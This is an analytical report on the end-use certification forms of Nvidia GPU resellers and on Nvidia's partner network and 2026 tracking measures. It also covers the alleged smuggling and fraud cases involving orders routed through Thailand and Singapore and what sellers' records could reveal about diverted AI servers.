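xByte is based in Bradenton, Florida. xByte Technologies' *Export Compliance Certification & End-Use Statement* covers purchases of Nvidia GPUs and related hardware, software and technical data, and makes no distinction between American and foreign customers. The customer first acknowledges that US export controls and sanctions apply. It then promises not to send or resell the products, directly or indirectly, to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), to any embargoed country, or to anyone on the US government's lists of barred parties. The third clause rules out military uses and weapons of mass destruction. Under the fourth, the customer may resell the products only in compliance with US law.

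The promise about China is stricter than the law, which allows such exports with a licence. But xByte does not mention companies outside China with a Chinese parent, although sales to them also need a licence. A customer that resold a server without a licence to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company would break only its general promise to obey export law, and might not realise it.

An authorised representative of the customer signs and dates xByte's form and gives a name, a job title, and the company's legal name and address. The form has no space for the end user, the customer's owners, the place of installation or the purpose of the purchase. It also has no space for an order number, model or quantity, so nothing on it identifies particular machines. Despite the form's title, the customer states only which uses it will avoid. xByte may collect the missing information elsewhere,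 for example on the order.

The fifth clause, the most useful to an investigator, requires the customer to keep records of the products' destinations and uses, such as invoices, shipping documents and end-use statements, and to produce them if xByte asks. The customer's files should therefore contain the details missing from xByte's form. However, xByte sets no retention period, and a customer that diverted the GPUs is unlikely to have kept honest records. The customer must also report any possible violation it learns of. xByte reserves the right to refuse or stop a shipment but does not commit to checking anything.

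Uvation's *Export Compliance Policy* dates from the controls that took effect on 17 November 2023. The buyer certifies that it will obtain the necessary licences before sending advanced chips to any of 45 listed destinations. It also promises not to supply companies elsewhere that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries. That promise covers the Singapore subsidiary that xByte's form leaves out. Uvation also explains that a change of end user within one country counts as a transfer. A distributor in Vietnam, which is on the list, may therefore need a licence to sell a server to a customer in the same city.

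The person who accepts Uvation's policy certifies that they have authority to sign for the company. Uvation does not ask there for the names of the end user or owners, or for an installation address, and it does not mention any checks. The buyer also promises not to use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. The threshold for a supercomputer is 100 petaflops of double-precision computing, or about 1,500 H100s at Nvidia's highest advertised rate, which a small fleet would never reach.

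Uvation's list is also out of date. It omits Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because sellers did not generally need a licence to ship there in 2023, but they have needed one since 19 November 2026. A buyer could now break the law by shipping a server to Kuala Lumpur without a licence, yet keep each of its specific promises to Uvation. The buyer's agreement would cover that shipment only through a general acknowledgement that the EAR apply.

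ASUS's *Appendix Export Control and Sanctions Compliance* contains contract clauses for distributors and a separate end-use certificate for purchasers. In the certificate, the purchaser promises not to resell, lease or transfer products unlawfully, and not to supply barred parties or unlicensed military users. The purchaser also states that no party on the main US lists owns 50 per cent or more of it. If the purchaser is not the end user, it makes the same statement about the end user to the best of its knowledge. ASUS therefore asks about ownership by firms on the Entity List even though BIS has suspended its own rule on such ownership until January 2027.

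But the purchaser can vouch for an end user without naming it, because the certificate has no space for the end user's name or the place of installation. The purchaser also need not disclose a Chinese owner that appears on no list. The purchaser must tell ASUS if a statement turns out to be wrong, and ASUS can end the contract if a statement is false. ASUS does not describe any procedure for finding out whether statements are false.

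It is also unclear how far the certificate applies to AI servers. ASUS excludes products classified under 3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z, which cover advanced chips and many machines that contain them. It does not exclude 5A992.z, BIS's example classification for servers. Read literally, the certificate would cover a 5A992.z server, although ASUS probably meant to handle all such machines separately.

ASUS demands much more of distributors on Russia than on export controls in general. A distributor must set up a way to detect resale to Russia by firms further down the chain, and must give ASUS information about its compliance on request. The penalty for a breach can reach 10 per cent of the value of the contract or of the exported goods, whichever is higher. The part of the appendix on general export controls is a single paragraph and doesn't require distributors to monitor later sales. The difference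 is probably because EU law requires exporters of certain goods to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts.

### A form that asks for facts

In Malaysia, a buyer must complete EMARQUE's *Enterprise AI Server Compliance Form* before the company will discuss a sale. EMARQUE supplies AI servers only for data centres in Malaysia and turns away anyone who plans to install, move or resell one abroad. The applicant gives its registered legal name and describes the workload, the application it supports and who in the organisation will use the server. The applicant also names the city and, if it has chosen one, the data centre, and must confirm four statements before submitting the form.

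EMARQUE accepts only email addresses at a company's own domain, which is a weak test because anyone can register a domain for a few dollars. Applicants that pass the preliminary assessment must then supply company, ownership, management, employee and data-centre records. A shell company can easily produce a registration certificate, but would have more trouble producing credible staff records. EMARQUE may also require a legal opinion from a qualified US lawyer, at the applicant's expense. The legal fee is a much larger share of the total cost when buying one server than when buying fifty, so the procedure may deter honest small buyers too.

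EMARQUE attributes these demands to manufacturers, distributors and US law. A reseller has little to gain from turning customers away, so pressure from suppliers probably explains much of the strictness. EMARQUE approves a server for one end user, application and location, and the customer must disclose any change. But it does not mention visits, so it may learn that a server has moved only if the customer reports it.

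| | xByte | Uvation | ASUS certificate | EMARQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End user | Not named | Not named | Not named, but the purchaser vouches for its ownership | Described at the start, then verified from documents |
| Owners | No question | Promise not to supply firms with a parent in China or certain other countries | Statement that no listed party owns 50 per cent or more | Ownership records after preliminary approval |
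| Place of installation | No question | Promise about countries only | Promise about countries only | City and data centre, which must be in Malaysia |
| Resale | Allowed if lawful | Treated as a transfer that may need a licence | Allowed if lawful | Not outside Malaysia; other changes need disclosure |
| Who answers | Authorised representative, who signs | Someone with authority to sign for the company | Purchaser | Applicant company |
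| Checks on the answers | xByte may ask for the customer's records | None stated | None stated | Review of documents, possibly a US legal opinion |

Buyers' promises have some legal value. American prosecutors must prove that a defendant broke export law wilfully, and a signed acknowledgement of the rules makes it hard to plead ignorance. But the promises help only after someone has found the diverted machine. An investigator needs a user's name and an address to find it, and EMARQUE is the only one of the four sellers whose form asks for both.

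### An ordinary order for a workstation

A US laboratory or company that wants a multi-GPU workstation may buy from a builder such as Puget Systems, BOXX, Exxact or Lambda. Export law requires none of the statements above for a domestic sale. The builder needs a name, contact details, payment, a delivery address and the exact configuration. If a business asks to pay later, the builder will probably check its credit, which provides some evidence that the company is real. Builders that offer a warranty also have a reason to record the machine's serial number, and perhaps those of the cards inside.

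Sellers may also have certificates related to state sales tax. A university exempt from the tax normally gives the seller a certificate to prove it. A company that buys machines to resell can usually avoid the tax by giving a resale certificate. The builder then knows that its customer is not the end user, but not who the end user is.

Sales staff often ask what software a customer plans to run, because a machine for video editing needs different parts from one for training AI models. The answer may remain in an email or a sales note, but the builder has no reason to verify it, since staff ask in order to recommend the right parts. A customer who already knows which parts to buy may be able to order without discussing the software. It is unclear whether the four builders ask anything more of a customer who orders several multi-GPU machines. US rules let them decide unless something about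 the order is suspicious.

A fairly small order can include a lot of computing power. Four workstations with four RTX PRO 6000 cards each have a combined TPP of about 128,000, roughly the same as a server with eight H100s. The server is better for training large models because its H100s exchange data much faster, but someone who wanted to run existing models could do a great deal with the workstations. If the buyer ordered one workstation from each of four builders, each builder would see an ordinary sale.

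The five-year retention rule in the EAR applies to people who take part in an export, so it does not cover a purely domestic sale. A builder will generally keep invoices for at least three years for tax purposes, and a warranty file for as long as the warranty lasts. California's privacy law requires larger businesses to disclose how long they intend to keep each type of personal information or, if they cannot give a period, the criteria they use to decide. If an owner ships a workstation abroad in its fourth year, the builder may no longer have the original order.

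Nvidia also sells some products through its own online store. NVIDIA's *Terms of Sale* allow but do not require the company to monitor where customers are buying from. It may block purchases by location, network address or device identifier, and the customer agrees to obey trade law. Nvidia can therefore refuse an order that appears to come from a prohibited country, but the location of a customer's computer at checkout does not show where the product will end up.

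### Who belongs to Nvidia's partner network

Many of the companies that sell Nvidia's products or build on them belong to the Nvidia Partner Network. Its programme page lists 14 types of partner. Four matter most for tracing machines: distributors, OEMs, solution providers (mostly value-added resellers) and system partners, which design and build machines and may sell them through other partners. Cloud companies that rent out Nvidia's GPUs are a separate type. Some types have three membership levels (Registered, Preferred and Elite). Partners move up by investing in training and working towards revenue and other goals.

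Nvidia's partner network had just passed 1,500 members in 2020, according to CRN's *Nvidia Expands Partner Program With New Incentives, Training*. In *How to Become an NPN Partner*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a company asked for the registration form and was told that Nvidia invites its partners and takes no applications. The thread ends with the remark "A reseller is not a partner." Nvidia's terms, however, refer to application and registration, so invitation may not be the only route, or the procedure may have changed.

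Many firms sell Nvidia hardware without belonging to the network. Those that join accept duties that have little to do with their customers' identity. The network's terms allow Nvidia to obtain a partner's monthly sales data from the partner's approved distributor. This data should show how many cards a workstation builder bought from that distributor, but not who bought the finished machines. The terms do not require partners to name end users, record serial numbers or report where a machine is installed, though Nvidia might require this in separate agreements with larger partners. Partners promise to obey the law, and Nvidia can end a membership at any time for any reason.

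The terms also make partners responsible for supporting the users of the machines they assemble. A user with a broken workstation therefore calls the builder, so Nvidia may never hear of the fault or the user.

Partners have a financial reason to tell Nvidia more. In 2020 Nvidia introduced a 1 per cent rebate on the Nvidia-based revenue of Elite partners in two areas, computing and visualisation. On a server that costs $300,000, the rebate is worth only $3,000. Nvidia also updated its partner portal to show partners their past revenue, rebates and registered deals more clearly. Dicker Data, a distributor with a New Zealand business, advertises deal registration and exclusive pricing on Nvidia orders. If Nvidia's registrations resemble Dell's, they usually name the end user, but a reseller with something to hide can choose not to register a deal.

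### What Nvidia can see of other companies' sales

Nvidia's quarterly report for the three months to 26 April 2026 gives some idea of how much the company knows about buyers further down its supply chain. It separates direct customers, such as server makers and distributors, from indirect customers, who buy through them. Three direct customers accounted for 54 per cent of Nvidia's $81.6 billion in revenue. The company estimates revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. It assigns revenue to countries by where the direct customer has its headquarters, and notes that the end customer and shipping address may be elsewhere.

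These are accounting rules, and Nvidia may know much more about large deals than its accounts require. But if it had a complete register of end users, it would not need to estimate what they bought. It probably knows least about who uses its workstation products, which it counts in its Edge Computing division with PCs, game consoles, robots and cars. The whole division brought in $6.4 billion, about 8 per cent of revenue, but must have far more customers than the rest of the business.

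Nvidia can connect some server makers' orders to a customer account through software registration. Customers who buy a subscription to Nvidia's business software have to register it before they can download the product. According to Nvidia's account instructions, someone who bought the subscription through a server maker may have to enter that maker's sales order number. A firm that registers on behalf of its clients needs a different email address for each client. Nvidia also puts some accounts under compliance review, which normally ends within 24 hours.

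A registration shows who claimed the software, who could be an IT contractor in another country. More importantly, the GPUs work without the subscription, so the owner of a diverted server can do without it, just as they can do without a warranty. Nvidia offers the basic drivers and programming tools for free, and most AI developers use open-source software on top of them.

### How Nvidia tightened its checks in 2026

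In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers to China. On 1 June Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Nvidia that it still listed Supermicro in its partner network. She asked whether the audit committee of Nvidia's board had reviewed how the company vetted customers and monitored products after sale.

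A month later, Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, linked the Supermicro investigations to Nvidia's stricter checks on servers. The Financial Times reported the details in mid-July, and The Standard summarised them in *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of Asian customers that had passed a tougher review, which more than halved the number allowed to buy its AI chips. It focused on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia builds a white list*, notes that these three countries had featured most often in diversion cases over the previous two years.

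In the new review, Nvidia's staff visited customers' data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users, rather than relying on a signed form alone. The US Commerce Department oversaw the review and backed it politically. Many of the customers that failed were "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. They could apply again after making changes.

These figures come from three unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify them. Even if they are right, they do not mean that half of Nvidia's customers in the region were diverting chips, because a neocloud might have failed for having Chinese tenants, which was then often legal, or for being unable to document who its tenants were. They do suggest that Nvidia had been selling, directly or through server makers, to many companies whose customers Nvidia had not examined closely.

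Nvidia added further conditions in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud companies in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's GPU monitoring system, to become official cloud partners. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia also told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. A provider that earned 49 per cent from Chinese customers would pass this test. To check compliance, Nvidia would need the provider's accounts and the true nationality of its tenants, neither of which is in any server maker's order file.

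After the new licence rule took effect on 19 November, Nvidia went further and told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to another Financial Times report, carried in The Straits Times as *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

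If the report is accurate, Nvidia has a lot of control over machines that other companies build and sell. Server makers depend on it for chips, so Nvidia can stop their shipments even without a contract with the buyer. But the halt could apply only to servers declared as going to one of the four countries. A buyer who gave an address in the United States or Taiwan and planned to ship the server onwards would not have shown up as a customer in Southeast Asia.

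On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia describes the free software as a secure way to verify the location and identity of its products (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Making the software compulsory changes what a regulator could learn from it. When a server maker's telemetry is optional, a machine may not report simply because its owner is cautious. But if a neocloud has agreed to connect all its GPUs and forty of them stop reporting, Nvidia has a good reason to send someone to look.

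The system covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement, a small share of those in use. Nvidia's data-centre division had revenue of $75 billion in the quarter to April 2026. If only half of that came from GPUs, at $50,000 each, the division sold about 750,000 of them in three months.

Resellers expect the changes to slow them down. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening, background checks and know-your-customer checks now faced a new layer of compliance. Its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, said the firm would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. Resellers that sell to neoclouds abroad may well have little choice but to make that promise. The requirement does not apply to a company that buys two servers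 for its own research, or to a customer who orders workstations from an American builder.

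## The Thai orders that compliance reviews did not clear, 2023–24

In October 2023 a reseller from Atlanta ordered 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the name of a company in Thailand. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China. US prosecutors allege that he and two partners meant to send them there all along. Despite the certificate, the seller never completed the order, and no servers shipped.

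The three men are the reseller Tommy Shad English, Matthew Kelly of New York State and Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong. The main official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). It is based largely on criminal complaints, in which an investigator swears to enough facts to justify an arrest. The defence has not yet answered them, and the law presumes all three men innocent. Everything here about their conduct and intentions is an allegation.

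Prosecutors describe the seller as a California hardware company and the chip maker as another California firm, but name neither. Some press reports name both, partly by inferring their identities from a model number on a purchase order.

### Three firms and a group chat

CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* (2026) draws on the complaint, which it mistakenly calls an indictment. English ran a company in Georgia that advertised itself as a distributor, value-added reseller and service provider for IT equipment. Kelly's firm in New York helped companies integrate their systems and advised foreign start-ups on entering the American market. Zheng's company in Hong Kong supposedly sold fitness electronics, a business with no obvious use for hundreds of AI servers.

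English seems to have been an established partner of the seller. In one message to the other two, he wrote that the chips were "like gold", that the suppliers were very strict about who got them, and that he could not risk losing the partnership. If the allegations are true, this fear did not stop him. Dell relies on a similar fear when it threatens resellers with suspension in its contracts.

The same message may help his defence. English wrote that he asked only for written assurance that nothing illegal was going on. Since prosecutors have to prove wilfulness, his lawyer could use the message to argue that he was trying to stay within the law. Prosecutors could reply that he would hardly have asked for such a promise unless he already suspected something.

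According to the complaints, the three began working together around May 2023. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Kelly set up a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership" to organise the purchase of thousands of servers. In June, Kelly told English that "they" needed more details about his company, its customers and its revenue. He pointed out that CDW, a large American reseller, had a nice website, company presentations and quarterly earnings reports. English answered that he had faked these things weeks earlier.

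It is unclear who "they" were, and the documents seem to have concerned English's own firm, not a Thai buyer. But the exchange shows a weakness in asking customers for background papers. A supplier can check figures from CDW, a listed company, against its public accounts. Small private resellers publish no accounts, so a supplier has little to check their figures against.

In July Zheng sent the group a message about what the chips were worth in China. Prosecutors cite it as evidence that all three knew where the servers would end up.

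### The first order

In October, English ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China but, at the time, generally did not need one for export to Thailand. English signed what the seller called an "Advanced Computing Certification", which stated that the servers were not destined for China or any other country with heightened export requirements. With this statement and a Thai buyer on file, the seller could apparently fill the order without applying to the government for a licence.

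If the 600 servers in the order each held eight GPUs and drew about 10 kilowatts, they would have needed 6 megawatts of power, before cooling. The Thai company should have been able to confirm which data centre would supply that power. BIS began recommending that sellers ask for such confirmation only in May 2025.

CRN gives different figures for the order. It describes a purchase order dated 29 December 2023 for 232 servers at $61,788,560, or about $266,000 each. The two accounts may be compatible. At that price, the 600 controlled servers would cost about $160 million, leaving about $10 million of the $170 million for the other 150, or about $68,000 each. That is a believable price for servers without advanced AI chips. The December purchase order could therefore cover a first instalment of the October order, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic.

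In January 2024 English transferred more than $20 million to the seller as part payment, which would be about a third of the price of 232 servers, or an eighth of the price of all 750. The payment was evidence that someone was serious about buying, but it did not show who would use the servers. It is also unclear whose money it was, though the sending bank's records would name the account holder. A payment from outside Thailand for a Thai company's servers would have been worth asking about.

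The order still had to go through a compliance review. While discussing the review by email, English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to the thread. The seller replied on 26 January that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied. It added that American companies may not sell to businesses or end users with headquarters in China. The law does not bar all such sales, but it did bar sales of servers with these chips unless the seller had a licence.

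In early February the chip maker did its own review and tried but failed to verify the end user in Thailand. According to CRN, the chip maker's employees expressed suspicions about the sale. The seller then placed a compliance hold on the order, stopping the sale until someone answered its questions, and refunded the part payment.

### What raised the doubts

English, who stood to profit from the sale, signed the certificate. It did not stop the order, which the seller still had open three months later. Truthful and untruthful buyers would have signed the same words, so the signature could not help the seller tell them apart.

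It later gave prosecutors a dated, allegedly false statement by a named person on the exact point that decided whether the seller needed a licence. Without that statement, English could more easily argue that he had passed on a customer's order without thinking about where the servers would go.

The first recorded doubts arose when an employee of the seller looked at the names on an ordinary email, worked out where Zheng's company was, and noticed that the supposed customer was missing. No end-use certificate records whom a reseller copies into its emails. The employee could notice the problem only because English had introduced Zheng himself. If English had instead added someone with an address at a Thai company's domain, the thread would have looked normal.

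This makes the email a poor model for a routine check. Sellers' files must contain many such threads, but a list of copied addresses would mean nothing to an investigator who didn't already know which customer to look at.

The chip maker's check would be easier to repeat with other buyers. Its staff tried to confirm the Thai end user themselves rather than rely on the reseller or the server seller. To pass such a test, the three men would have needed more than a signed form. They would also have needed a convincing company in Thailand, with people willing to vouch for the order. The chip maker could also enforce its conclusion, because the seller could not build the servers without its chips.

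It is unclear what the check consisted of. It could have been a search of a company register, a phone call to the buyer or a visit to a data centre, and a well-prepared front company could pass the first two. It is also unclear whether the chip maker reviewed all orders of this kind or acted because the seller had reported its concerns. If the seller's concerns prompted the review, both safeguards depended on English's mistake with the email.

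An unsuccessful check does not prove that a buyer is fake, either. A genuine Thai company might have ignored a telephone call from an unfamiliar foreign firm. When an order is worth $170 million, both suppliers can justify holding it until the buyer proves it is genuine, and a real buyer has good reason to help. An order for two servers would hardly justify the same effort, and the chip maker might never learn the buyer's name.

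### A second Thai company

The alleged scheme continued after the first order failed. In March 2024 Kelly used the Chinese messaging service WeChat to send Zheng a draft message for recruiting partners. According to the draft, they had a few customers in China, "a banned country for distribution", and each order brought millions of dollars in profit. They wanted people who could find customers for GPU systems or act as a "pass through partner" for the buyers in China.

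Zheng replied 28 minutes later, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." He said those lines would draw the US government's attention. When Kelly said he had already told other people much the same, Zheng answered that they were only talking and nobody could use it as evidence against them.

The following month English tried to order another 500 servers from the same seller for a different Thai company. He signed an "End User Certification" naming that company as the end user. CRN describes the request as 500 GPUs, which would fill only about 63 eight-GPU servers, and the difference remains unexplained.

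The second certificate was easier to check than the first because it named an end user. A seller can contact an end user, look up its owners and ask where it will install the machines, but a statement that servers are not going to China is hard to test before they ship. This deal also failed, but prosecutors do not say why. The seller may have checked the end user, or may have remembered what happened in January.

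It is not clear why the seller considered a second order from English. The seller had told him in writing that the first one looked wrong, and a seller who sees a red flag must resolve it before going ahead. The sales staff who received the new order may not have known about the hold. They may also have treated the new Thai company as a new customer, in which case they would have found the earlier order only by searching the seller's records for English's name. Investigators may already have known about him and wanted the seller to keep talking, but no public evidence supports this.

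Prosecutors say the three men used the names of the two Thai companies. That leaves open whether the companies were real businesses, whether they agreed to take part, and whether Kelly's search for partners turned up the second one. No public account appears to connect either company with the Bangkok company that Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identifies as the buyer in a separate $2.5 billion case.

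### An anonymous tip and a detained phone

BIS learned of English's company from an anonymous email in early 2024, according to CRN. The sender alleged that the company was trying to ship the seller's products to China through another country, and attached screenshots of emails between English, Zheng and others. The tip therefore probably came from someone with access to those emails, such as an employee of the seller or a person on the buyers' side.

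*'Do Not Mention China'* (Lucas, 2026) gives a different version, in which both the seller and the chip maker alerted law enforcement. Tom's Hardware thought the seller had probably reported the men, but said it was unclear how the authorities had caught them. CRN's account is the most detailed, but an employee could have written anonymously without the company's knowledge. It is therefore still not known whether the seller itself reported the first order.

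Whether sellers report the orders they refuse matters to anyone who hopes to use their records to find diverted machines. A seller that refuses an order and tells nobody protects itself, but the buyer can go to another seller that doesn't know about the refusal. US export rules generally do not require companies to report orders they turn down. In this case BIS apparently received copies of the emails within weeks, and English still placed a second order in April.

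The investigation then took about two years to reach court. On 13 February 2026, US officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport on his arrival from Rome and detained his laptop and phone. CRN reports that the phone contained the "GPU Partnership" messages. Prosecutors obtained the complaints on 20 March.

The case therefore seems to rest on business documents and private messages. The documents show what English ordered, in whose name and with what assurances, but they would also be consistent with a reseller whose Thai customer had deceived him. The messages are the main evidence that the three men intended the servers for China, and no seller would have had them on file. Because the charge is conspiracy, prosecutors do not have to show that any server left the United States.

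Officers arrested Zheng on 22 March, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. In May Gerut reported that Zheng was in custody without bail and that the government had until June to decide on formal charges. English's lawyer declined to comment, and Kelly did not respond. No news outlet appears to have reported an indictment, a plea or a trial date by early December 2026.

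## The servers Dell and Supermicro sold to buyers in Singapore

No seller shipped the servers that English ordered for Thailand, but buyers in Singapore did obtain servers from Dell and Supermicro, and the machines then went on to Malaysia. Prosecutors accuse the buyers of lying to the sellers about who would use the servers. Because the alleged crime is the lie itself, prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone broke an export rule, or where the servers are now. No court is known to have reached a verdict, so the claims here about what the accused said and intended are still allegations.

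### What the buyers allegedly told the sellers

Police and customs officers raided more than 20 sites on 26 February 2025 and arrested nine people, Fortune (2025) reported. The next day, prosecutors charged three of them, the Chinese national Li Ming and the Singaporeans Alan Wei and Aaron Woon. Two weeks later, prosecutors told a court that the case involved US$390 million in transactions, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore prosecutors say US servers fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). The police were investigating 22 people and companies in all. Wei's lawyer asked to see proof of the value of his client's transactions. About US$250 million of the total involved Wei and Woon, and US$140 million involved Li, Devaraj (2025) reported in *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*.

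Li allegedly controlled a company named Luxuriate Your Life. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026), he made false statements to Supermicro twice in November 2023. He said that the company would hold the servers and lease them to other companies, and that he was one of its employees. An earlier version of the charge alleged he said that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user. A company that leases out its servers may never use them itself, so a seller who heard about the leasing plan had good reason to ask who would lease them.

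If Li ran the company while posing as an employee, a check on its owners might not have exposed him. Prosecutors told the court that he and his wife had close ties to a nominee shareholder of a company involved in the case, meaning someone who holds shares on another person's behalf. *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025) also describes a charge that Li gained access to a bank account to make and receive transfers for Luxuriate Your Life. The police now say the account belonged to another company. It is unclear whether Supermicro received money from this account, but if it did, the payment record would show a payer other than the buyer.

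Wei was chief executive of Aperia, a Singapore technology group, and Woon was its head of sales. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they and the finance chief, Jenny Lim, allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and ASUS that one of three Aperia companies would be the end user. One early charge concerns a statement to Supermicro that the servers would go only to the "authorised ultimate consignee" or end users. The wording suggests an end-use certificate, but the document does not appear to be public.

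Prosecutors charged Lim in April 2026, more than a year after her colleagues. In *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), the police identify the company she allegedly helped deceive as the Singapore branch of Dell Global B.V. In July, prosecutors added charges against her and brought the first charges against the companies themselves.

### A plausible buyer and a steady flow of servers

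On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) places the transactions between May 2024 and February 2025.

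Dividing the US$250 million in the Aperia case by 917 gives about US$273,000 per server, close to the US$266,000 on the purchase order in the Thai case. The 917 servers could therefore account for most of the US$250 million, although prosecutors have not publicly connected the two figures. If each server held eight GPUs, Aperia passed on about 7,300 GPUs.

The Thai order was for 750 servers at once, while Aperia sold Shi's companies an average of 22 servers about once a week. If Aperia bought from its suppliers in similar quantities, the servers in each order would have needed only about 220 kilowatts, which many data centres could supply. Aperia had three suppliers, so none of them would necessarily have known the total.

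Aperia was also easier to believe than an unknown company in Thailand, because one of its companies was Aperia Cloud Services and a cloud company has an obvious use for servers. A seller who checked its registration and line of business would probably have found nothing wrong, since the alleged lie was about what Aperia would do with the servers after delivery. Luxuriate Your Life should have raised more questions. At US$270,000 each, US$140 million would buy about 500 servers, which would draw about 5 megawatts. Supermicro could have asked which data centre would house them, but it is unclear whether it did.

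### What Singapore could see

K Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, explained the case to reporters on 3 March 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) shows that the authorities could establish little from records in Singapore. They knew that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia, but not whether they had stayed there. Shanmugam said there was some basis for assuming that the servers had gone elsewhere, but he would not speculate about China. He could not give the number of servers, and would say only that they "may contain Nvidia chips".

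"We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said. Singapore had asked the United States for information because the suppliers had links there, and had asked Malaysia because the servers had gone there. The suppliers' order files, which were outside Singapore, should have shown which chips the servers contained and how many servers there were. Malaysian customs records might have shown whether the servers left Malaysia again.

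The police began with an anonymous tip, as BIS did in the Thai case. As far as is known, no seller's routine check led them to the buyers. Shanmugam said only that the tip did not come from a foreign government, so it could have come from someone at a supplier.

Billing addresses would have been a poor guide to where Nvidia's chips were. Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but products physically delivered there made up less than 1 per cent of its revenue, according to *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025).

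### Fraud law instead of export law

Singapore does not enforce American export controls. Its foreign minister told Parliament in February 2025 that Singapore would enforce controls agreed between countries, but had no legal duty to enforce those that one country imposes alone. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in a written answer to Parliament, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026), that Singapore would investigate only breaches of its own laws. A shipment that breaks only BIS's chip rules is therefore not an offence in Singapore, but lying to a supplier to obtain the servers can be.

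Shanmugam described fraud as making false statements to induce someone to do something they otherwise would not have done. A buyer who falsely claims to be the end user to get a seller to ship servers fits that description. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

An end-use certificate can serve as evidence that a buyer lied, as in the Thai case, but how much it helps depends on what the seller asked. If Aperia said it was the end user while planning to resell the servers, invoices to another company in Singapore could help prove the lie. A promise not to send servers to China, like the one on xByte's form, is harder to prove false. Prosecutors would need evidence from abroad, or private messages showing that the buyer never meant to keep the promise.

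Shanmugam told reporters that customs declarations about the servers' final destination might also have been false. But the fraud charges the police have described, including the first ones in February 2025, concern statements to suppliers. Prosecutors may be able to test those statements without tracing the servers beyond Malaysia.

People who later buy servers obtained by fraud can also face charges. The police treat Shi's purchases as money laundering because they say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the 917 servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. He is not charged with lying to Dell or Supermicro. Each of his 41 charges carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to S$500,000. A company that buys nearly new servers from a supposed end user now has a reason to ask what the seller told the maker.

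These penalties apply only after somebody uncovers the lie, and the profit from lying can be large, so the certificate is a weak barrier at the time of sale. Prosecutors allege that Wei put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds, equal to about 11 per cent of the US$250 million in his case, into a house worth S$55 million.

### When the seller's records are abroad

A fraud case of this kind relies heavily on evidence from the seller. The seller's files contain the alleged lie, and its staff can say whether they would have gone ahead with the sale if they had known the truth. Evidence that they already knew, or did not care, would help the defence. Singapore police can presumably get evidence from Dell's local branch easily, but Supermicro's headquarters are in California.

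The police ran into this difficulty when they investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes the investigation, which also began in February 2025. Companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. To find out whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore, the police needed records from the servers' countries of origin and final destination.

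The Singapore police asked for information about Supermicro, but the company gave "limited cooperation", according to the ministry. Singapore raised this with the US authorities in July 2025 and repeated its request several times from September. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information to investigators. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

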